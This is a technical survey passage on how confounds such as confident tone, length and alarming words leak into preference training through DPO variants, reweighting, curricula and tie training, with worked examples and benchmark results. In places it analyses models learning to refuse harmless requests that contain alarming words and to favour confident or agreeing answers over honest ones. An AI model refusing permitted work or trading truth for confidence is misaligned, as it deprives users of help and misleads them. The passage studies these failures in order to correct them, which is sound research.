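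Falling weights can help if the chosen responses already have more of the confound on average. Suppose a more confident model wrote many of them, so the average confound difference is 0.9. If the variance of that difference is 9 and $w_c = 1$, exponential weights $e^{ks}$ shift the average by $9k$, because their slope is $k$ times their value.

| Weight | Average confound difference |
|---|---|
| $e^{0.1s}$ (rising) | 1.8 |
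| Equal | 0.9 |
| $e^{-0.1s}$ (falling) | 0 |
| $e^{-0.2s}$ (falling faster) | −0.9 |

The weights in the last row overcorrect, and a model trained on them would learn to prefer hesitant answers. A developer would need to know the size of the bias in advance to choose the right slope.

The formula assumes a normal distribution, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on that assumption. For example, a hedging phrase is either present or absent, yet a weight that rises with the margin still favours confidence as long as tone is independent of the value. If the scorer penalises the confound, as some newer reward models penalise length, both effects reverse. Weights that peak at middle margins have rising and falling parts whose effects may cancel, and a hard threshold changes the weight at only one margin.

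Two other conditions matter more. If the confound is correlated with the value, a rising weight can increase the confound's average even when the score doesn't depend on the confound, so the average no longer shows what the model will learn. If the weights are based on the same score that set the labels, they can't change the ratio of value to confound in the two-feature model, which is why falling weights don't help in that case and also why filtering did no harm.

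### DPO's built-in weight

Ordinary DPO also weights each pair's gradient by $1 - \sigma(s)$, where $s$ is now the implicit margin of the policy in training. The weight falls as the margin grows, which is the same shrinking slope that causes gradient starvation. If a policy has learned only the confound, and its margin is 2 on congruent pairs and −2 on conflicting ones, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so each conflicting pair counts about 7.4 times as much as a congruent one.

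This reduces further learning of the confound but doesn't remove what the policy has learned. Training stops changing $w_c$ when the weighted average of $\Delta c$ is zero. If the unweighted average is $m_c$ and the confound is still normal and independent of the value, Stein's lemma gives

$$w_c = \frac{m_c}{\text{Var}(\Delta c)} \cdot \frac{E[1 - \sigma(s)]}{E[\sigma'(s)]}$$

If $m_c$ is zero, the confound's final weight is also zero. Otherwise the confound keeps some weight, and the falling slope only determines where that weight stops growing. The second fraction is 2 when margins are close to zero and approaches 1 when the policy ranks every pair correctly by a wide margin. In the example with an average of 0.9 and a variance of 9, $w_c$ would therefore settle between about 0.1 and 0.2.

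The built-in weight can also be high for wrongly labeled pairs. Once a policy has learned to prefer the hedged answer "Canberra" to the confident answer "Sydney", a pair in which the rater chose Sydney has a negative margin. If that margin is −3, the pair has a weight of 0.95. The weight on these pairs increases as the policy learns calibration.

### Objectives with a target margin

Several variants of DPO require the margin to reach a target $\gamma$:

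$$L = -\log \sigma(s - \gamma)$$

The weight on a pair becomes $\sigma(\gamma - s)$, where $s$ is the pair's margin and $\gamma$ is the target margin. With a target of 2, the weight starts at 0.88 when the margin is 0 and falls to 0.5 only when the margin reaches 2.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, set the target from a separate score for each response:

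$$\gamma = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

The method, ODPO, can take these scores from a reward model, a classifier or human ratings. In the main experiments, $f$ is the logarithm and $\alpha = 1$. A pair with a score gap of $d$ then has a starting weight of $d/(1+d)$, or 0.09 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.67 for a gap of 2. Because the weight rises with the gap, a confound in the scores that widens a pair's gap also increases its weight.

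The effect is clearest when $f$ leaves the gap unchanged, a version that Amini and colleagues also tested. If the scorer computes $u_v \Delta v + u_c \Delta c$ from the same features as a log-linear policy, the target combines with the margin inside the loss, and the result is exact:

$$w_c^{\text{ODPO}} = w_c^{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\, u_c$$

The same holds for the value. ODPO therefore adds a fraction of the scorer's weights to those that DPO would have learned. In the earlier dataset where raters judged only the value, DPO gave the value a weight of about 0.4 and the confound none. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a scorer that gives the value a weight of 1 and the confound a weight of 2, those become 0.9 and 1.0, so the policy gives the confound more weight than the value.

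Amini and colleagues acknowledge that a biased reward function can pass its bias on. Their tests could not easily have detected this, because in the sentiment and toxicity experiments the same classifier supplied both the targets and the final scores. ODPO's advantage over DPO was largest with little data. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half, while DPO barely changed it. On summaries, where human ratings set the targets, ODPO beat DPO in 48% to 62% of direct comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. That test used only 100 prompts.

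SimPO, another 2024 method, uses the same target for every pair. It also drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by the response's length. The developer sets the target, so it can't introduce a scorer's confounds. In the small-margin approximation, a constant target multiplies every learned weight by $1 + \gamma/2$, which preserves any bias already in the data.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the target dynamic by basing it on the policy's own margin for each pair. Pairs with large margins get higher targets and pairs with small or negative margins get lower ones, on the theory that small margins indicate unreliable labels. A constant $\tau$ limits how far the targets spread.

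Any confound the policy has already learned would enter these targets directly. Suppose it contributes 2 to the margin of congruent pairs and −2 to that of conflicting pairs. If the method sets targets of 0.5 and −0.5, a conflicting pair counts about 4.5 times as much as a congruent one, compared with 7.4 times under DPO. The dynamic target therefore weakens DPO's built-in correction for the confound.

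Sun and colleagues found an average improvement of 4.4% over other methods on two chat benchmarks. With 20% of labels flipped at random, adding dynamic targets to SimPO raised a Mistral model's average win rate from 23.1% to 24.7%. Random flips are unrelated to tone, so this doesn't test the case where raters consistently prefer confident answers.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the strength of a preference from the uncertainty about it. The annotators' rating $k$ of how much better the chosen response is sets the target, and a scale $q(x)$ for each prompt controls how sharply the loss responds to a shortfall:

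$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{s - \tau k}{q(x)}\right)$$

To estimate the scale, they train five pilot models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and record each pilot's implicit margins on the remaining fifth. They then train a small network to predict the scale from the prompt. Margins below the target tend to raise the scale, which usually reduces a pair's influence. The scale is limited to between 0.5 and 2. When the margin equals the target, a pair with a scale of 2 has a quarter of the weight of a pair with a scale of 0.5.

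A confound could enter through either part. Annotators who like confidence may rate confident answers as much better. If the pilots share a confound, they will do poorly on conflicting pairs, and the scale will mark those prompts as uncertain. This risk seems greatest for refusal, because the scale depends only on the prompt, and the prompt contains the alarming word. If the pilots refuse the question about killing a Python process, the final training could give that question less weight.

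Khorasani and colleagues prove that length alone can distort the scale. If two prompts have the same average response length and the same margin per token, the one whose responses vary more in length gets the larger scale, even though its preferences are no less certain. Dividing each response's log-probability ratio by its length removes this effect.

With that correction, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat its DPO counterpart on 65.3% of 800 prompts, compared with 56.6% when the scale was the same for every prompt. The responses were slightly shorter than DPO's. However, the judge was a Skywork reward model, and the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedging, so the higher win rate doesn't rule out overconfidence.

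### Upweighting what a first model gets wrong

Work on shortcut learning deliberately uses falling weights. A first model learns the easy feature, and its mistakes identify the examples where that feature predicts the wrong answer.

Learning from Failure, which Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, introduced, trains two networks at the same time. The loss for the biased network gives extra weight to examples that it already classifies well, which strengthens its reliance on the easy feature. The other network learns from every example with the weight

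$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the two networks' losses on that example. Suppose the second network gives the correct label a probability of 70%. If the biased network gives it 99%, the weight is 0.03. If the biased network gives it 5%, the weight is 0.89.

The method relies on the confound being easier to learn than the value. Nam and colleagues tested this with coloured digits. A network trained on images where colour predicted the digit 99% of the time recognised 50.3% of digits in balanced data, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on balanced data. When the task was to recognise the colour instead, accuracy stayed near 100%. For honesty, the biased network should learn agreement or confident wording only if those are easier to learn than truth.

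Just Train Twice, from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, is simpler:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes over the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on the full dataset, with each of those examples repeated many times.

On Waterbirds, the collected errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Such images made up 19.1% of the errors but about 1% of the training data. The particular images mattered little, since swapping each error for a random image from the same group lowered accuracy on the worst group by less than one percentage point.

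The set of errors has to stay fixed. When Liu and colleagues updated it every 10 passes, accuracy on the worst group was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50. DPO recalculates its built-in weight at every step, which may be partly why that weight is a poor substitute for a fixed list of conflicting pairs.

### Optimising for the worst group

If the developer knows each example's group, training can target the worst one directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, apply it, minimises

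$$\max_g\; (\text{average loss on group } g)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. Each time it draws an example, it multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model with a step proportional to the group's weight. Groups with high loss therefore gain influence until their loss falls.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds:

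| Method | Group labels on training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 91.2% | 78.0% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 93.5% | 91.4% |

For all of these results, the researchers chose the settings using group labels on a validation set. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice fell to 62.5% on the worst group and Learning from Failure to 44.1%, both worse than ordinary training. But Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with a validation set of only 119 labelled images.

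Group DRO also needs strong regularisation or early stopping. A large network can fit every training example, which leaves the loss near zero in every group, so changing the group weights has almost no effect. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues got 76.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group using group DRO. A much stronger penalty on large network parameters raised this to 84.6%, but the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3%. Preference training often makes only one or a few passes over the data, so near-zero loss is probably less of a problem there.

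Fixed weights that make rare groups count as much as common ones did nearly as well on Waterbirds, at 88.0%. On a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, they reached only 64.8%, against 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal weights don't account for how hard each group is to learn, and here they made the model concentrate on a rare group at the expense of others.

### When the errors are label noise

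A mislabelled example also has a high loss. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of images, the first model uses only the background, and 20% of labels are randomly wrong. The model's errors are then the correctly labelled images whose background doesn't match the bird (4% of the data) and the mislabelled images whose background does (19%), so about 83% of the examples that the second stage repeats have the wrong label.

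Experiments confirm how damaging this is. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) randomly flipped training labels and measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | Study | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
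|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Oh and colleagues | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Learning from Failure | Oh and colleagues | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Just Train Twice | Oh and colleagues | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Uncertainty-based weights | Oh and colleagues | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | Jo and colleagues | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Weights from a clean reference set | Jo and colleagues | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

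With 20% of labels flipped, Just Train Twice averaged 13.5% accuracy, far below chance, so it had mostly learned the wrong labels. Learning from Failure largely kept its accuracy on Waterbirds, but on CelebA, a dataset of faces, its worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% to 8.0% with only 10% of labels flipped.

The two methods that remained accurate do not use loss to find conflicting examples. Oh and colleagues upweight examples on which the first model is uncertain. A model can confidently reject a wrong label, but it is more likely to be uncertain when the bird and the background disagree. Jo and colleagues use a small validation set with clean labels and known groups, and upweight training images that resemble the conflicting validation images with the same label. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a small group-labelled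 set to choose weights, and reports only a slight loss of worst-group accuracy with up to 40% of the other labels corrupted.

Errors in preference labels are often worse than random flips because they occur mainly where the value and the confound conflict. Jo and colleagues tested a similar case by flipping labels only in the conflicting groups. As the share of flipped labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, a method that corrects labels by comparing neighbouring examples fell from 88.1% to 7.5% on Waterbirds. Their own method still reached 78.3% with 60% of the labels flipped. Its advantage came from a trusted set of examples. In preference training, the equivalent would be pairs that experts had checked for the value itself.

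### What the groups would be

For refusal, the four groups depend on whether a request is harmful and whether it contains alarming words. A developer can find the words automatically but needs a reliable way to judge harm. A reward model that reacts to the same words would put the harmless Python question in the harmful group. If the data has no examples from one of the groups, reweighting cannot add them.

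A natural first step for honesty is to group pairs by whether the user's claim is true and whether the chosen response agrees with it. Pairs in which the user is wrong separate truth from agreement, because a truthful response cannot agree with a false claim. Honesty also depends on what the model believes, so the grouping would need an estimate of that too. This grouping would not have helped much with the OLMo 3 data, where users almost never corrected a fact.

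Calibration is harder because the right amount of confidence depends on how often the model is correct. In the earlier comparison of "95% sure" and "70% sure" versions, the overconfident first version gained a reward lead because the model was right 70% of the time. If the developer groups the pairs by whether the answer is correct and weights the two groups equally, the lead falls to zero, but this also discards the 70% success rate that the model needed to learn. Group DRO gives the same result, because any preference between the two versions increases the loss on one of the groups.

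For all three values, the developer has to correct the labels before focusing on the worst group. Suppose one group consists of pairs in which raters chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one. A model that has learned calibration will have a high loss on this group, so group DRO will give the group more weight.

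## Training on easy pairs first

Curriculum learning trains a model on easy examples before hard ones. In preference training, developers sort the pairs by difficulty and sometimes drop the hardest. The usual measures of difficulty depend on a scorer, so a confound that the scorer rewards can determine which pairs count as easy.

### Measuring difficulty

The learned step is the point in training after which a model always ranks a pair correctly by a set margin. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets that margin at 0.4:

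$$\text{LS} = \min\{t : s_{t'} > 0.4 \text{ for all } t' > t\}$$

where $s_{t'}$ is the implicit margin after $t'$ steps. The researchers measured it on 300 test pairs, in ten runs for each of four models with different training data and random seeds. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time.

Finding the learned step requires scoring each pair after every update, which takes a lot of compute. Validation loss takes less compute to find. One trains a model on half of the data and computes its DPO loss on the other half. The correlation between validation loss and the learned step was about 0.93 for all four models.

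The score gap is an explicit margin, such as the difference between a judge's ratings of the two responses. A small gap marks a hard pair. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratings that come with the dataset, so it needs no extra computation. The score gap and validation loss may not mark the same pairs as hard. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4's score gaps overlapped heavily between easy and hard pairs, while Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation.

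### Easy for a confounded model

Validation loss is $-\log \sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the scoring model's implicit margin for the pair. The loss falls as $s$ rises, so sorting pairs from low to high loss sorts them from large to small implicit margins. Keeping the easiest half therefore filters for large margins, and it can select for a confound in the same way.

Suppose the scoring model gives the value a weight of 0.5 and a confident tone a weight of 1.5, and every difference is +1 or −1.

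| Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | Hesitant and wrong | +2 | 0.13 |
| Confident and wrong | Hesitant and correct | +1 | 0.31 |
| Hesitant and correct | Confident and wrong | −1 | 1.31 |
| Hesitant and wrong | Confident and correct | −2 | 2.13 |

A pair in which a confident wrong answer was preferred to a hesitant correct one counts as easier than the same pair with the right label. If the four kinds of pair are equally common, the chosen response is confident in every pair in the easiest half, and wrong in half of those pairs.

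*Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (Weinshall and Amir, 2018) defines an example's ideal difficulty as its loss under the best possible hypothesis. If that hypothesis depends only on correctness, both kinds of correctly labelled pair are equally easy, and mislabelled pairs are hard. Validation loss approximates this ideal only when the scoring model has learned the intended value.

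### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues first compared three ways of presenting the data: all pairs in random order, all pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest pairs in random order. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla, with a reward model as the judge. When the pairs ran from easy to hard, performance improved at first and then declined once training reached the hard ones. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall.

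The easiest pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs. The method that Gao and colleagues built on this result, Selective DPO, does both:

1. Split the data at random into two halves and train a model with DPO on each. Do this three times, which gives six scoring models.
2. Score every pair with the three models that did not train on it, and average the losses.
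3. Keep the easiest pairs (50% for UltraFeedback) and train a new model on them, from easy to hard.

On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge, the results were as follows.

| Model | Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% |

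The raw win rate rose by 16.4 and 9.8 percentage points, which is where the paper's headline gain of 9 to 16% comes from. The length-controlled win rate rose by 12.0 and 6.7 points, so controlling for length removes between a quarter and a third of the gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer responses and suggest that a bias in the data causes this.

Response length doesn't explain this. In the paper's appendix, hard pairs tended to have longer responses than easy ones, though the overlap was large and the difference was not statistically significant. Dropping the hard pairs should, if anything, have left shorter training examples.

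A rerun by Pang and colleagues gives less support to the method. Starting from the same Llama model, but with GPT-4.1 as the judge, Selective DPO raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. On a Llama model already trained to follow instructions, Selective DPO had a length-controlled rate of only 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. Pang and colleagues were testing a rival method, and a result that low may reflect a failed run, but Selective DPO's advantage depends on the setting.

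Neither paper measured calibration or refusal, but both reported scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and so has some bearing on honesty. In Gao and colleagues' results, Selective DPO scored 1.2 to 2.3 points below DPO on three models and 2.9 points above it on the fourth.

The share of pairs kept made a larger difference. With Mistral, keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the TruthfulQA score from 52.0 to 57.2, above DPO's 53.1. On school mathematics, the same change raised Selective DPO's score from 14.5% to 28.6%, still below DPO's 30.4%. Gao and colleagues say the low mathematics score arose because the method had dropped many mathematical pairs as too hard, and because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that broke the required format. Either way, the next-hardest 10% of pairs contained something useful.

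### Beyond the model's capacity, or in conflict with a confound

Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs harm training because they exceed the model's capacity. To test whether wrong labels caused the decline, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, but the decline persisted. Mixing random pairs into every batch or changing the learning rate did not prevent it either.

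They then trained Qwen models of three sizes. The best share of the data was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion, which suggests that larger models can use harder pairs.

Conflicting pairs would produce the same results. If raters chose the honest, hesitant answer but the scoring model scores confident answers higher, the pair is hard but its label is right, so flipping the label would introduce an error. A larger model may also handle such pairs better. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that, for tasks of a given difficulty, models with more capacity relied less on spurious features.

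The flipping test doesn't rule out label errors either. If 30% of the hardest pairs were mislabeled, flipping the labels on all the hardest pairs would leave 70% mislabeled. The test shows only that most of the original labels were probably right.

Gao and colleagues' example pairs are more informative. In the three easiest, the chosen response is plain and concise, while the rejected one is childish and full of giggles. In the three hardest, the chosen response is wordy or gushing, and the researchers consider two of the labels wrong. The scoring models had evidently learned to reject wordy or gushing responses, so pairs where one was chosen got a high loss. But in the two mislabelled pairs, the plain response was also the better one, so dropping them removes errors without losing anything of value.

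The pairs near the point where performance began to fall had correct labels and involved long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. They fit the capacity explanation. Nine examples are too few to tell how common each kind is, but the hard pairs in this dataset evidently include both label errors and difficult tasks.

For calibration, conflicting pairs are likely to be more common among the hard pairs. Fein and colleagues' reward models penalised hedging, and a scoring model that did the same would give a high loss to most pairs that reward a hedged correct answer.

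To find out why a pair is hard, one could rewrite both responses in the same tone and score them again. If the loss falls sharply, the tone made the pair hard. If it stays high, the model probably can't tell which answer is better, or the label is wrong. Comparing models of different ability would help identify label errors, because a mislabelled pair should not become consistently easier as models improve. Inamdar and Anderson (2026) look for problems that do become easier in this way in *Level Up*.

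### Hard pairs with a different loss

Pang and colleagues attribute some of the harm to DPO itself. When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, an effect called likelihood displacement. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on pairs from the largest score gap to the smallest, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the 7,387 hardest pairs in UltraFeedback.

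On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO, but it did worse than DPO on a second chat benchmark, Arena-Hard. With a cutoff that sent about half of the pairs to supervised fine-tuning, MixDPO's length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%.

Fine-tuning on only the hedged correct answer from a conflicting pair could teach a model to write such answers, but it leaves out the comparison with the confident wrong answer.

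### When order matters

For a log-linear policy, the DPO loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If training continues on all the pairs until it converges, their order doesn't affect the result. If training instead converges on each slice of the data before moving to the next, only the last slice affects the result, as Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) point out in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*.

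Preference training often makes a single pass and stops well before convergence, and then order can matter a lot. Suppose every label follows the value, half of the pairs are congruent and half are conflicting. The differences $(\Delta v, \Delta c)$ are $(1, 3)$ in congruent pairs and $(1, -3)$ in conflicting ones. A small step on one pair changes the margin of another in proportion to

$$\Delta v_1 \Delta v_2 + \Delta c_1 \Delta c_2 = 1 - 9 = -8$$

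so each step on a congruent pair makes the model worse at conflicting ones, and vice versa. The table gives the weights after a short pass, found by solving the equations for gradient descent with very small steps. The learning rate times the number of steps is 1 for each half of the data.

| Order of training | Weight on the value | Weight on the confound |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0 |
| Congruent half only | 0.22 | 0.65 |
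| Congruent, then conflicting | 0.58 | −0.43 |
| Conflicting, then congruent | 0.58 | 0.43 |

If training stops after the congruent pairs, the model gives the confound three times as much weight as the intended value. Training next on the conflicting pairs overcorrects, and the model then prefers hesitant answers even when they are wrong. Further passes over the whole dataset would return the confound's weight to zero in every case.

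Language models show similar interactions. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) estimates how training at one level of difficulty changes the loss at another. Training on hard Sudoku puzzles helped considerably with easy ones, but this transfer was much weaker for mathematics and code.

Large experiments on image classifiers also suggest that the order of examples matters mainly when training is short or labels are noisy. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained over 25,000 models for *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020). With 35,200 training steps, starting with either easy or hard examples was no better than ordinary training. Starting with easy examples helped when training lasted 1,760 steps or fewer, or when labels were noisy.

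Saglietti and colleagues find a benefit from easy examples in a single pass too, but they define difficulty differently. Their easy examples vary little in irrelevant features, which makes the relevant ones easier to identify. For honesty, this would mean starting with pairs whose responses match in tone and length. Ordering pairs with a confounded scoring model would instead put first those in which tone strongly favours the chosen response.

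Evidence about order in preference training is harder to interpret because most methods change several things at once. Curry-DPO (Pattnaik and colleagues, 2024) trains on pairs from easy to hard, but Gao and colleagues note that its positive results also relied on using several pairs per prompt and updating the reference model during training. *CLewR* (2026) applies a curriculum to machine translation and treats a pair as easy when its two translations differ greatly. It repeats the easy-to-hard order in every pass so that the model doesn't forget the easy pairs.

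*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) isolates the effect of training order. Its method trains a model on a sequence of reward models that represent different users, as intermediate steps towards a user whose preferences are hard to satisfy. Shuffling the sequence, with the same amount of training at each stage, gave worse results throughout. However, the stages differ in what they reward, so the result may not apply to sorting pairs from one dataset by difficulty.

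### Networks already learn easy examples first

Even with randomly ordered data, a network tends to learn easy examples early. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) studied why in *Lazy vs hasty* by comparing ordinary networks with copies forced to behave almost linearly. In this "lazy" regime, a network's internal features barely change during training.

The researchers used Waterbirds and CelebA, where the task was to detect blond hair. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so gender is a confound. The researchers compared ordinary and lazy networks at points where both did equally well on examples that fit the spurious correlation. Early in training, the ordinary networks did worse on examples that contradicted it. Later the gap mostly closed, and on Waterbirds the ordinary networks finished slightly ahead.

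A simplified model that George and colleagues solve exactly suggests a reason. In the lazy regime, how fast the model learns a pattern depends on how much the pattern varies in the inputs. In the ordinary regime, it also depends on how closely the pattern tracks the labels, so the model learns spurious features early when they fit most examples.

The same tendency protects against random label errors. When the researchers mislabelled 15% of the images in another dataset, the ordinary network spent longer learning only the correctly labelled ones. Stopping training early can therefore keep a network from memorising errors, but it can also leave the network relying on the confound. A low loss early in training doesn't show whether an example has a correct label or merely fits the shortcut.

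Further training may not erase the shortcut. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found that networks retained spurious features even after fully learning the core ones.

### Starting with balanced data

Progressive data expansion is a curriculum that begins with balanced examples instead of easy ones. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, base it on a theorem about a two-layer convolutional network. Each example contains a core feature of strength $\beta_c$ and a spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$, which agrees with the label in a share $\hat\alpha$ of the training data. The network's response $x$ to either feature grows roughly as

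$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta A x_t^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ depends on the feature's strength and how often it matches the label. Because the growth depends on $x^2$, a modest lead quickly becomes a large one. If two features start at the same level and one has twice the $A$ of the other, the faster one is at about 100 times its starting level when the slower one has only doubled.

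The network learns the spurious feature first when

$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3 (2\hat\alpha - 1)$$

If the spurious feature matches 95% of the labels, it needs to be only about 4% stronger than the core feature. If it matches 60%, it needs to be about 71% stronger. The theorem shows that the network then learns the spurious feature while its response to the core feature barely changes, so it misclassifies every example where the two features conflict.

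At $\hat\alpha = 0.5$ the condition can't hold. Congruent and conflicting examples push the spurious feature in opposite directions, and Deng, Yang and colleagues prove that the pushes cancel from the start of training. Their method uses this in two stages:

1. Train briefly on a subset with equal numbers from every group, as many as the smallest group can supply.
2. Add the remaining data a little at a time, with a lower learning rate, while keeping the optimiser's momentum (a running average of past gradients) from the first stage.

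On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.0% after the first stage and 90.3% after the second, compared with 70.0% for ordinary training and 86.7% for group DRO in the same study. Resetting the momentum between the stages made the network learn the background again. In a test on artificial data, adding all the remaining examples at once gave a worst-group accuracy of 74%, while adding them gradually gave 93%.

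The first stage of preference training would need equal numbers of congruent and conflicting pairs, with labels that someone has checked for the value itself. The first stage of refusal training would need all four kinds of prompt. A curriculum based on a confounded model's validation loss does almost the opposite, because it starts with congruent pairs and leaves correctly labelled conflicting pairs until late or drops them.

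None of these studies tried a balanced start on preference pairs. The gradual second stage would probably not be enough if the remaining labels consistently reward the confound, because each added batch would push the model back towards it.

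## Reducing a confound's weight with ties and matched pairs

Filtering, reweighting and curricula use the pairs a developer already has. A developer can also add new pairs in which the confound does not predict which response wins. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, in which the new pairs are ties. The two responses are equal in the intended value but differ in the confound, and one is randomly labeled as chosen.

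### How a tie acts on the weights

A tie has $\Delta v = 0$ and $\Delta c = d$, so its margin is $m = w_c d$, whatever the value's weight. Suppose the confound gives one response a lead of 2. If the coin picks that response, the pair pushes the confound's weight up with a slope of 0.12. If the coin picks the other response, the pair pushes the weight down with a slope of 0.88. The downward push is much stronger, so the confound loses weight on average. For small margins, the average loss over the two outcomes is

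$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big] \approx \log 2 + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

Ties therefore act like a penalty on $w_c^2$. Ordinary regularisation penalises every weight, including the one on the intended value, but a tie penalises only the weights on features that differ between its two responses. The penalty's gradient falls to zero when the confound's weight does.

The winner must be chosen by coin toss. If the formatted or confident response always won, the pairs would teach the model to prefer it, as happened when a few hundred pairs taught a reward model to favour bold text.

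In the DPO equilibrium, ties change only the average squared confound difference. With $k$ ties for each ordinary pair, and an average squared confound difference of $T$ within the ties, the confound's weight becomes

$$w_c = \frac{2\,(S_{vv}\, m_c - S_{vc}\, m_v)}{S_{vv}\,(S_{cc} + kT) - S_{vc}^2}$$

Ties leave the numerator unchanged, but the denominator grows with $k$, so the weight shrinks towards zero without changing sign. Because $T$ is an average of squares, doubling the confound difference within each tie has the same effect as using four times as many ties.

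Ties change the value's weight even though they do not penalise it, because the model has to fit the same preferences while relying less on the confound. In a simulation with five value features and five confounds, Moya and colleagues compared the value's weights with those the model would have learned without any confounds. Adding ties closed about 80% of the gap.

### Ties in the filtering example

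In the worked filtering example, every label was correct, but filtering on a contaminated score had kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest margins. The table covers those pairs with ties added. The confound difference within the ties has a standard deviation of 3, as in the unfiltered data.

| Ties per ordinary pair | Weight on the value | Weight on the confound | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
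| 0 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 85% |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.08 | 93% |

With one tie per pair, the value's weight doubles and the confound's weight falls by almost half.

These figures come from the small-margin approximation, which is rough here because the filtered pairs have large margins. Under the full loss, ties help even more as training continues. Accuracy moved towards 60% without ties, but with them it slowly approaches 100% because only the value's weight can keep growing.

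Ties help less when the confound affects the labels. If the same score had set the labels, a model trained on all the pairs would choose the response with more of the value 60% of the time. Adding one tie per pair would halve the confound's weight but raise that rate only to 69%, because training on the ordinary pairs would still reward the confound.

### What Moya and colleagues proved and tested

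For log-linear policies with small margins, Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce how much the confounds contribute to the variance of the margins. If the confounds vary equally and independently of one another, their combined weight falls to at most this fraction of its former size:

$$\frac{\alpha \lambda}{\alpha \lambda + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and $\lambda$ and $\sigma^2$ are the average squared confound differences in the ordinary pairs and the ties, respectively. With 30% ties and $\sigma^2$ five times $\lambda$, the fraction is about a third. The proof assumes that the ties do not strengthen the signal that drives the confounds' weights. With one value and one confound, the confound's weight shrinks even without this assumption, but with several confounds a badly chosen set of ties could violate it.

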